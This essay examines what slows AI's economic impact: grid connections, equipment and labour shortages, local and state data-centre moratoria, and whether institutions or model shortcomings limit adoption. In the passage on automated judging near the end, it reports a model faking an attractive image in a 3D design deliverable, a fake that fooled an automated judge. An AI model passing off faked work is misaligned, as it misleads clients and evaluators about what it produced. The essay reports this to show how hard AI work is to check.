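FERC oversees the interstate grid and states oversee sales to customers, so both can claim authority over a data centre that connects directly to high-voltage lines. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for users above 20 megawatts. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to fix their own rules or justify them. This was less than the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

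The grid operator PJM had a plan to cut power to large users that didn't have matching new generation. In October FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected most of the plan, saying it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new data centres and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

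This part of the delay is institutional. Engineers already know how to disconnect a data centre for an hour, but regulators have spent more than a year working out who may require it and on what terms.

### Permits or equipment?

In PJM's area, the queue is no longer the main obstacle for new power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that about 57 GW of projects have completed the studies and been offered or signed a connection agreement. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing. Permitting accounted for 29 percent of the changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, supply-chain delays for 23 percent, and other causes for the rest. These figures count changes, not months lost, so they don't show which problem caused the most delay.

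The equipment shortage alone now delays gas plants by years. Gas turbines and the large transformers that connect them to the grid take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Building a gas plant used to take about two years in total and now takes at least four, so a company that ordered one today would wait until about 2030, even with every permit in hand. Developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating and storage capacity in 2026, but only 6.3 GW of it was gas. Most of the rest was solar, batteries and wind, which grid operators count on much less during peak demand.

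Skilled workers are scarce too. SemiAnalysis estimates that data centre construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. The country has only about 10,200 boilermakers, the specialists who assemble high-pressure parts for the most efficient gas plants.

These shortages are mostly physical limits, and manufacturers are responding to high prices. But a new factory can take two or three years, and many companies were unprepared because American electricity demand had hardly grown for two decades. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect it to operate until 2028. Faster permits would shorten the wait for a power line or pipeline, but would do little to shorten the wait for a turbine.

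### Ways round the grid, and what they cost

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. But Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, argues that American power supply will probably keep up with demand. His main reason is that energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford unusually expensive electricity. The strength of this argument depends on the price of the alternatives to an ordinary grid connection.

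#### Generating power on site

Behind-the-meter power is electricity generated where it is used, without relying on the public grid. Elon Musk's company xAI made it famous in Memphis in 2024. Its data centre could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid at first, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. For its next data centre in the city, xAI put the power plant a few hundred metres away in Mississippi, which let turbines run for up to a year without an air permit.

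A power plant big enough for a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook and colleagues. That is at most about 15 percent of what Stargate's Abilene campus costs per gigawatt. Pandey and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a gigawatt of AI computing brings in $10 to 12 billion a year in cloud revenue, so waiting two years for the grid would lose far more revenue than the plant costs. But the plant's electricity is often much more expensive than grid power.

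Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and suggest that the total could exceed 40 GW by that year. Such plants will supply only about 3 GW of computing equipment by the end of 2026, so the total would have to grow roughly thirteenfold in two years. Manufacturers have firm orders for 75 GW of generating equipment, but an order doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built, and some buyers are already reselling turbines because their projects failed. The shift to on-site power looks plausible, but the forecast's timing looks very optimistic.

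These plants have problems that grid customers rarely face:

- Turbine makers have sold out past 2030, which has pushed data centres towards gas engines and fuel cells. One buyer paid 46 percent above the original price, including all costs, for an earlier turbine delivery.
- AI training makes power demand jump up and down several times a second. At xAI's first Memphis site these swings reached 10 to 20 megawatts and threatened to wear out the generators, so the company added 150 megawatts of batteries.
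- An isolated plant needs spare generators to match the grid, which is available about 99.93 percent of the time.
- People nearby breathe the exhaust. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that found a jump in nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI's turbines arrived.

#### Using less power at peak times

Utilities build the grid to meet demand in a few very busy hours a year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25 percent, by partly shutting down at peak times, the existing grid could supply another 76 GW. This cut equals about 22 hours a year at full power. A gigawatt data centre that earns $12 billion a year would lose about $30 million, far less than the cost of its own power plant.

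Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be making their demand flexible if it were easy. Operators have to pause or move computing work without breaking promises to customers, and they may need batteries or generators to cover the gap. Utilities also need regulators to approve contracts that let them interrupt the supply. FERC has approved one version for the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Texas has approved a similar arrangement in which a 150-megawatt user might have to drop to 100 megawatts when lines are full. Flexible demand is probably the cheapest way to get more power quickly, and institutions are a large part of what holds it back.

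#### Moving somewhere easier

Large developers keep land in many places, so when one site runs into trouble, they often withdraw quietly before a public vote and build elsewhere. Texas attracts many of them because gas is cheap there and pipelines that stay inside the state need far fewer federal approvals. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, also lets power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are complete, provided they reduce output when lines are full.

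Developers who move to another site pay for spare land and abandoned designs, and they may have to start a new set of applications. Moving works well for training AI models, because training doesn't have to happen near users. Epoch has sketched how a company could spread a single 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

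### China's faster grid

China added 434 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. The blog includes a warning that these categories differ, and solar panels produce much less than their rated capacity on average, but the gap is still very large.

China also builds transmission quickly. Construction of a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui began in January 2016, and the line entered service in 2019. SunZia is about a quarter as long, but its developers spent fifteen years on it before construction began. A state-owned company, State Grid, plans, builds and runs the lines across most of China, and local objectors have little power to stop it. Besides these institutional advantages, China has kept its factories and experienced crews because its electricity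 demand has grown fast for decades.

China has plentiful power but doesn't lead in AI computing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and access to chips has limited the country more than power has.

### Has the delay slowed the total?

If slow grid connections were already limiting AI as a whole, growth in computing capacity should be slowing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, but it attributes the earlier pace to a surge after ChatGPT's release. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before the next generation of chips.

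Growth in the total stock of chips has slowed as well. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. By November its estimate for the past year was 2.6-fold, according to its *Data Insights*. This could happen without a power shortage. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the stock will grow at the same rate once the chips from the 2023 surge become a small part of it.

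Chip sales are an imperfect test, because a company can buy chips that it has nowhere to plug in. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company had this problem. The size of actual data centres is better evidence. The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who check sites by satellite, forecast how much capacity the biggest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026. Over six months, that forecast changed by only about 1 percent, and their forecast for leased data centres changed by less than 5 percent.

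*AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) interviews Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who expects 50 to 60 percent of data centre projects to take longer than the one or two years that companies hope for. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's steady totals, because many developers announce dates they could never have met, and a careful forecaster leaves those projects out from the start.

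So far, slow connections have moved projects and raised their cost without visibly reducing how much gets built. Companies might still have built more if connections were instant, since Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. The strain should increase. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the United States is adding only about 15 GW a year of power that grid operators can count on at peak times, for all users. They expect data centres alone to add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, and the grid's spare capacity to run out in 2027.

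## How much has political opposition slowed data centres?

A developer with money, equipment and a power supply still needs permission to build a data centre, and in 2026 many American communities began refusing it. By early October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Yet the biggest US technology companies were starting more construction than ever, because most of the bans did not affect projects that were about to be built.

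### Why people object

In recent polls, people worried most about the environmental impact of large data centres, their cost, and big technology companies moving in nearby, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The cost concern is largely about electricity. A big data centre can need new power lines and plants, and households fear that utilities will add the expense to everyone's bills. People also object to noise, bright lights, generator exhaust and the water that many sites use for cooling. Clayton Tucker, elected Texas agriculture commissioner in November, said ranchers everywhere told him that data centres threatened their dwindling water supplies (ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026)).

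Some opponents object mainly to AI itself, which they fear will take jobs and give a few companies too much power. They can raise these objections at county meetings about data centres, whereas they have no vote on new AI models.

Secrecy has added to the distrust. Some developers ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, though Amazon and Google have begun to drop these. Others describe their projects vaguely. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) cites an Ohio county's guide that warns officials to watch for terms like "light industrial" in permit applications.

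In a March Gallup poll, 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, according to an article for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, 2026). Opposition is strong in both parties. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, has identified 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

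### What a moratorium stops

A moratorium is a legal pause on new permits or construction. Most last 6 to 12 months, according to the *Moratorium Nation* website, and give local officials time to study the effects and write permanent rules.

*Moratorium Nation*, a legal survey (Bommarito, 2026), traces local moratoriums to American states' general power to protect public health, safety and welfare. States pass part of this power to local governments through zoning laws. A county can use it to stop accepting or approving applications for one kind of building. Judges usually defer to the county's decision if reasonable people could disagree about whether it serves the public.

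But a local government can't use a power that its state hasn't given it. Pennsylvania and Virginia don't allow local moratoria. Virginia's Loudoun County, the largest data centre market in the world, decided it could not lawfully impose one and made developers seek special approval for each project instead. A developer sued Hill County for $100 million over its moratorium, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning authority. The county withdrew the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

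Moratoria don't close data centres that are already running, and they often exempt projects that already have permits. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day pause in June that doesn't affect existing projects (Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026)). But of the 348 moratorium texts Bommarito analysed, 77 percent contained no exemptions and 59 percent did not define what they were banning. Under such a moratorium, a developer who has already spent money under a permit may have to go to court to keep building. One such company is suing Chatham County, also in North Carolina, after spending more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site.

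Bommarito found at least 222 moratoria in 30 states by April 2026. His count includes bans on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage, but most are on data centres. Of the 213 with known dates, local governments adopted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026, an increase from about five a month to more than thirty. Later counts differ. ABC 10 News San Diego reported nearly 500 communities with a pause or ban, and eleven days later Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the number of moratoria at just over 300.

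### Billions of dollars or a few gigawatts?

Estimates of the damage vary even more. Data Center Watch adds up the value of the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. The research firm SemiAnalysis assesses whether each project in a moratorium area will actually be delayed by the pause.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Projects that opposition blocked or delayed | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
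| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | The same | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2026 | Capacity in moratorium areas that faced delay | 1.5 of about 20 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | The same, without the Texas permit freeze | 2.3 of about 21 GW, in three projects |

The dollar figures are hard to convert into gigawatts because a project's value may or may not include its chips. Stargate's Abilene campus costs at least $33 billion per gigawatt, and at that price $68 billion would pay for about 2 GW. Cloudburst, another Texas project, is valued at just over $10 billion for 1.2 GW, and at that rate $68 billion would pay for about 8 GW.

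Data Center Watch also combines blocked and delayed projects in one total, so a project delayed by three months can add as much as one that is cancelled. Many of the blocked projects might not have gone ahead even without opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that opponents often defeat rezoning requests for projects that exist only on paper, with no equipment on order and no grid agreement, but rarely slow funded projects that are already under way.

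SemiAnalysis's method has the opposite weakness. It covers only places with a moratorium, so it misses projects that failed because a council refused to rezone the land or because the developer gave up after angry meetings. Its October figure also leaves out the Texas permit freeze, which may be the biggest delay.

Neither method counts projects that developers never propose. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that governments increasingly restrict data centres before any developer has applied, which may deter developers from applying at all. The fall from 75 projects to 45 is therefore weak evidence that opposition is easing.

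Old estimates also reappear with new explanations. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (August 2026) attributed an estimated $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects to more than 100 local bans and restrictions. Bommarito credits the same figure to a Data Center Watch estimate from early 2025, before most of the moratoria existed.

The SemiAnalysis audit is the better guide to how much computing capacity will open in the next year or so. It checks whether a moratorium covers the site, whether the project still needs the permit that officials have stopped issuing, and whether the moratorium will last until the developer needs that permit. Most moratoria fail at least one of these tests.

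SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027. Tom's Hardware quotes a SemiAnalysis forecast of 38 GW for the same year. That figure is almost certainly for the United States, since *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts 33.8 GW in the top 20 states alone. About three quarters of that 33.8 GW was already under construction by November. The 2.3 GW of likely delays is about 6 percent of the 38 GW forecast for 2027.

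### New York, Texas and New Mexico

In June, New York's legislature voted to halt permits for a year for data centres that would draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the bill, but on July 14 she issued a narrower executive order, which became the country's first statewide moratorium. It pauses state environmental permits for data centres of about 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Meanwhile, the state will study their effects on electricity, water and air, and write guidance for towns that negotiate with developers.

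Maine almost became the first state to ban data centres, but its governor vetoed the ban in April because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity in the state, so the ban would have made almost no difference to the national total.

Texas matters far more. SemiAnalysis expects it to provide close to 30 percent of the capacity the country adds in 2028. On August 3 the state began auditing requests to join the grid and halted new data centre connections until the audit was finished. Developers could still plan to generate their own power, but on September 21 the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing the permits they needed to do so.

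The grid operator, ERCOT, was due to file its audit on December 10, and another agency was reviewing water use. Even after the audit is filed, the state still has to decide whether to start issuing permits again. Barkin and colleagues thought some projects could absorb the delay if permits resumed around December 10.

Even without a moratorium, opponents in New Mexico helped delay the air permits for Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus with the troubled gas pipeline. State officials had planned to decide on the permits in April, but they postponed the decision to July and ordered a public hearing, citing public comments and the developers' own plan to change the application. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would hand over capacity in the first half of 2027.

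The developers caused some of this trouble themselves. They asked for pollution limits very close to the legal threshold, and they hadn't secured the turbines for at least one of the two power plants. The case fits Knuhtsen and colleagues' view that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but delays permits, hearings and land rights by months.

### What the November elections changed

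Data centres weren't among the top issues for most voters in the midterm elections on November 3, but campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them. Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. According to a Data Center Watch count reported by ABC News, 12 of the 34 winning candidates for governor support bans or moratoria, and 32 want tighter rules of some kind. Voters approved nearly all of the 47 local measures to restrict data centres, with 77 percent of the vote overall.

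Texas again matters most. Its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature gives communities a say, protects household bills and ends tax breaks for data centres. The legislature's regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. The permit freeze will have lasted about eight months if it continues until the session ends, and nearly a year if it continues until new rules take effect in late summer.

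An index of chip makers' shares fell 12.2 percent on November 5, its worst day since March 2020, as investors reacted to the midterm results, according to *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing* (Sean, 2026). The bank UBS estimated that about 30 percent of the capacity due in 2028 was at risk of a pause.

Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues calculated the data-centre capacity planned for 2028 in states whose next governor might want a pause. If the less restrictive candidate won every race, the total would be 5.7 GW, mainly because both candidates in Ohio and in Oregon supported a pause. Adding Texas raises the total to about 24 GW, out of the 62.2 GW they expected nationwide.

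Much of that 24 GW may still open on time. In the October audit, only about a tenth of the capacity in moratorium areas faced delay, and the same share of 24 GW would be less than 3 GW. But that audit mostly covered short local pauses and projects that were well advanced. Most of the projects planned for 2028 hadn't started construction, so more of them will still need permits.

New conditions threaten data centres less than a freeze on permits does. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade, change its cooling system or offer credits on household electricity bills, but it can't get a permit that the state has stopped issuing. Some conditions amount to a veto, though. Pennsylvania now requires a local government's consent before the state will issue permits, according to McGuireWoods.

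### Could Washington overrule the bans?

President Trump supports data centres. A week after the elections, Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already had the legal tools to override state moratoria and should use them quickly. An attempt to do so would probably end up in court. The federal government has no general power over land use, so it would have to rely on a narrower power, such as its authority over interstate electricity.

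In July the administration tried to reduce one cause of the opposition. Trump was expected to announce that 23 governors had signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to keep data centre costs off household bills (Rowe (2026), in *WATCH LIVE*). The House of Representatives was also considering a Ratepayer Protection Act.

State legislatures could overrule their own towns and counties more easily, as some have done to get housing built. According to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), this is unlikely because data centres are so unpopular.

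Congress could also extend the bans nationwide. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced bills to stop construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The idea had little support in July, but Frank Pallone, then the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy, has also called for a national moratorium. Even with Democrats in control of Congress, Trump could veto a moratorium.

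### When local refusals would start to add up

The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even 500 bans leave most of the country open. Developers can move most AI training projects elsewhere, so they need only one place to agree, which is the main reason so many refusals have had so little effect on the total. The refusals have still raised costs, because companies now have to lobby hundreds of local governments and follow rules that differ from place to place (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

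This could change if several large states stopped issuing permits at the same time, including permits for on-site power, and did so for longer than developers can wait. The Texas freeze already covers on-site power. Oregon has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits until July 2027, but no group of states comparable to Texas has yet done the same.

The small delays so far are weak evidence about 2028 and beyond. Data centres take so long to develop that many of the projects the 2026 bans discouraged would not have opened until the end of the decade. Morales (2026), in *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028 despite bans*, reports that capacity will nearly double by 2028, or nearly triple if sites at risk of delay are included. About half of the possible growth by 2028 is therefore at sites that could run late, because of opposition or for other reasons.

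Even a long freeze might not reduce the amount of computing much if chips run short first. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips may become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. In that case, some of the delayed buildings would have had to wait for equipment anyway.

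## Is the impact slow because of institutions, or because models still fall short?

Bans and slow grid connections limit how much computing power AI companies can add, but they don't explain why most firms get so little from the AI they can already buy. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity over three years in which models kept improving.

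One explanation for AI's slow impact is that rules and slow organisations keep capable models out of most work. Another is that models do better in tests than on the job. Both predict a gap between test scores and economic effect, so the gap alone doesn't favour either explanation.

Asking the people involved may not reveal whether institutions or models are the limit. Suppose an insurer tests a model that decides claims about as accurately as its staff, but a year later the staff still decide every claim. The manager blames the compliance department for refusing to approve the model, which sounds like an institutional limit. But if the department refuses because the model makes absurd mistakes on unusual claims, the limit is technical and the department would approve a better model.

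Test scores can mislead. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam rewards recalling information, which language models do well. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of their argument, also describes a "capability-reliability gap", in which a model may be able to do a task but not reliably enough for anyone to delegate it.

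### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people talk about slow diffusion to gloss over what the models can't do. He later shortened this to "diffusion is cope", where "cope" is slang for a comforting excuse.

Patel compares AI with a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, even though they can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a newcomer may need months to become useful. An AI with the abilities of a human worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and once the company had vetted it, the company could run as many copies as it wanted. Such an AI should spread faster than new hires do. Today's models haven't spread that fast, so Patel concludes that they lack something employees have.

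Patel thinks models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that a company could easily train a model to do it. Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job. Laboratories prepare slides differently, and the tasks change from day to day.

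Patel has the same trouble in his own business. He has tried for years to get models to do simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and rates their work seven out of ten. He can't coach them over several months as he would an employee, so he still hires people. This is better evidence than the hiring comparison, because Patel doesn't need a legal department's permission to use a model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), he also blamed the Fortune 500's slow progress on abilities the models lack rather than on stodgy managers.

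One weakness of the hiring comparison is that employers, insurers and courts have spent centuries learning to deal with human workers. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join the economy immediately. Many do, but licensing can keep out even workers whose abilities nobody doubts. A surgeon who moves to the United States, for example, usually has to repeat years of hospital training before operating on anyone.

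The comparison is also about an AI that can do a whole job. If a model can do only half of a job, the company that buys it has to find out which half, rearrange the rest and decide who is responsible for mistakes, which takes time even if everyone is willing.

### Amodei's reply

In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies but "not infinitely fast". He described two fast exponential curves, one for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy.

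His evidence for the second curve was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year. Revenue rose from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. The company added another few billion in January 2026, though Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year.

His best example of delay was Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Start-ups adopt such tools many months sooner than a large food seller does, even though Claude Code is easy to install and he sees no reason why a developer at a big company should start using it later. At the big company, lawyers have to approve the tool, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Leaders have to decide that it's worth perhaps $50 million, explain the decision to the managers below them and plan how 3,000 developers will get access. Old software that checks code before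 release may also need rewriting, which the model could do if somebody told it to.

This comparison is useful because both companies can buy the same tool, so the tool's missing abilities can't easily explain why one starts using it later. But the delay he describes is months long, which doesn't support the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The revenue figures are harder to interpret. Corporate lawyers and compliance departments changed little between 2023 and 2025 while the models improved enormously, which suggests that better models drove much of the growth. But sales of any successful new product can grow exponentially at first, even if the product stays the same. Patel emphasised how small the revenue still was, writing that it was four orders of magnitude below what companies would pay for real substitutes for knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.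 Anthropic's revenue alone was about $10 billion, which made the gap nearer a few thousandfold. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would close a thousandfold gap in three years, so the two men could draw very different conclusions from similar numbers.

Patel and Amodei disagreed less than the slogans suggest. Patel accepted that diffusion might slow things slightly. Amodei agreed that a "country of geniuses" didn't exist yet, though he guessed it was only one to three years away, and said models' unreliable use of ordinary computer programs was partly holding back deployment. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after such a system existed, or five at the very most. He said he couldn't buy computing power as if the money were certain to arrive at once, because being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company.

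### What would tell the explanations apart?

The two explanations make different predictions about where AI should already be having large effects.

| Evidence | If institutions are the main limit | If the models are the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fields where nobody has to approve the work | Large effects already | Small effects there too |
| Real projects judged only on quality | AI does about as well as people | AI does much worse |
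| A better model arrives but the rules stay the same | Output hardly changes | Output soon rises |
| Different organisations use the same model | Results differ widely | Results are similar |

A shortage of human attention could also slow AI's impact. AI may produce more than people have time to check, test or use. Work should then pile up before the step that needs a person. Catalini and colleagues expect this shortage to become the main limit on growth.

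### Mathematics needs no permits

Mathematicians need almost no permission to use AI, and a computer can check some of their results immediately. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone could verify the counterexample extremely quickly.

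On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

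Takeda, by comparison, will have waited fifteen months between the main results for its psoriasis pill and the FDA's decision. Part of that wait protects patients from harm that a wrong proof can't cause. But the contrast fits well with the view that institutions slow AI's impact, since AI transformed mathematics, which has no gatekeeper, within months of becoming good enough.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to train models on, which weakens the comparison. A company can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward it whenever a computer confirms the answer. Amodei told Patel he was almost certain that models would master tasks with verifiable results, and that his small doubt was about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. AI therefore has both technical and institutional advantages in mathematics. Its success there shows that models aren't generally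 too weak to do important work, but it doesn't show that they would do equally well in accounting or architecture if every rule disappeared.

### Freelance projects with no gatekeeper

A better test would use work that needs no permission but that a computer can't easily mark. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects of this kind, including animation, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each project came with the client's instructions, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

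AI agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals. Human evaluators then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. No lawyer, regulator or sceptical manager was involved, so a low score had to result from the AI's shortcomings.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One common failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Patel was right about this kind of work when he published his essay that December. Removing every institutional barrier would have achieved very little, because clients would have rejected nearly all the work.

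Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for the previous version and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Some of the earlier increase came from a better setup around the models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, so the first could revise it. These changes are technical progress too, but a business that just uses a chatbot on its own won't get the same results.

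The index shows why a rising success rate can have little economic effect for a long time and then a large one. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge each deliverable. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, a client who tried AI on every project would spend about seven and a half hours checking for each usable result, and might as well hire a professional. At 41.3 percent, the checking would take 28 minutes. Real clients would need longer, because the evaluators had a professional's version to compare with, but checking time per usable result would still fall about sixteenfold. Models can therefore be impressive long before they are useful, even if no institution causes the delay.

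Checking AI work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its verdicts on older models' work agreed with people's. But it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape.

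Even a score of 41.3 percent leaves more than half of the projects unfinished, and the index leaves out some of the hardest work for AI. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. Each project also came with everything needed to complete it, so the index doesn't test whether a model can pick up a company's unwritten habits over six months, the ability Patel says is missing.

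#### What happened to the freelancers?

The freelance market offers another test, since a client can replace a freelancer with AI without anyone else's approval. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the job categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7 percent, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one.

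If institutions were all that held back capable models, demand should have fallen much further in a market where using them requires no permission. Among models from that period with published scores, the best achieved about 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index, so a small fall is roughly what we would expect if models still fell short. But the study ended before the large improvements of mid-2026, so repeating it would be very informative.

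Demand for labour is an imperfect measure, because AI can also create work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists several reasons why an occupation may survive after AI can do many of its tasks. Institutions may insist that a human be accountable. The occupation may also survive for reasons that aren't institutional, because customers prefer dealing with a person, the job requires someone to be physically present, or lower prices increase demand.

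### Where the extra code goes

Companies have used AI most intensively in programming, and software firms mostly make their own rules. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues normally review. Developers could use AI tools without spending limits.

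He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Very little changed when the chief announced the goal. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when the developer started using AI, and kept growing with heavier use. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may have caused some, all or none of it.

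Learning and organisation seem to explain why this improvement was gradual, since everybody had access to the same tools. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though productive developers may have chosen to use AI more. Developers who used AI also didn't gain clearly more than non-users after any of three major model releases. This seems to be evidence against the view that the models' limitations slowed the impact, but the comparison is weak because so few developers were still working without AI by then.

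AI use raised output by 44 percent in software projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. Old code can be hard for a model to understand, which is a technical limit, but it is also expensive to replace, as shafts and belts that still worked were for mill owners.

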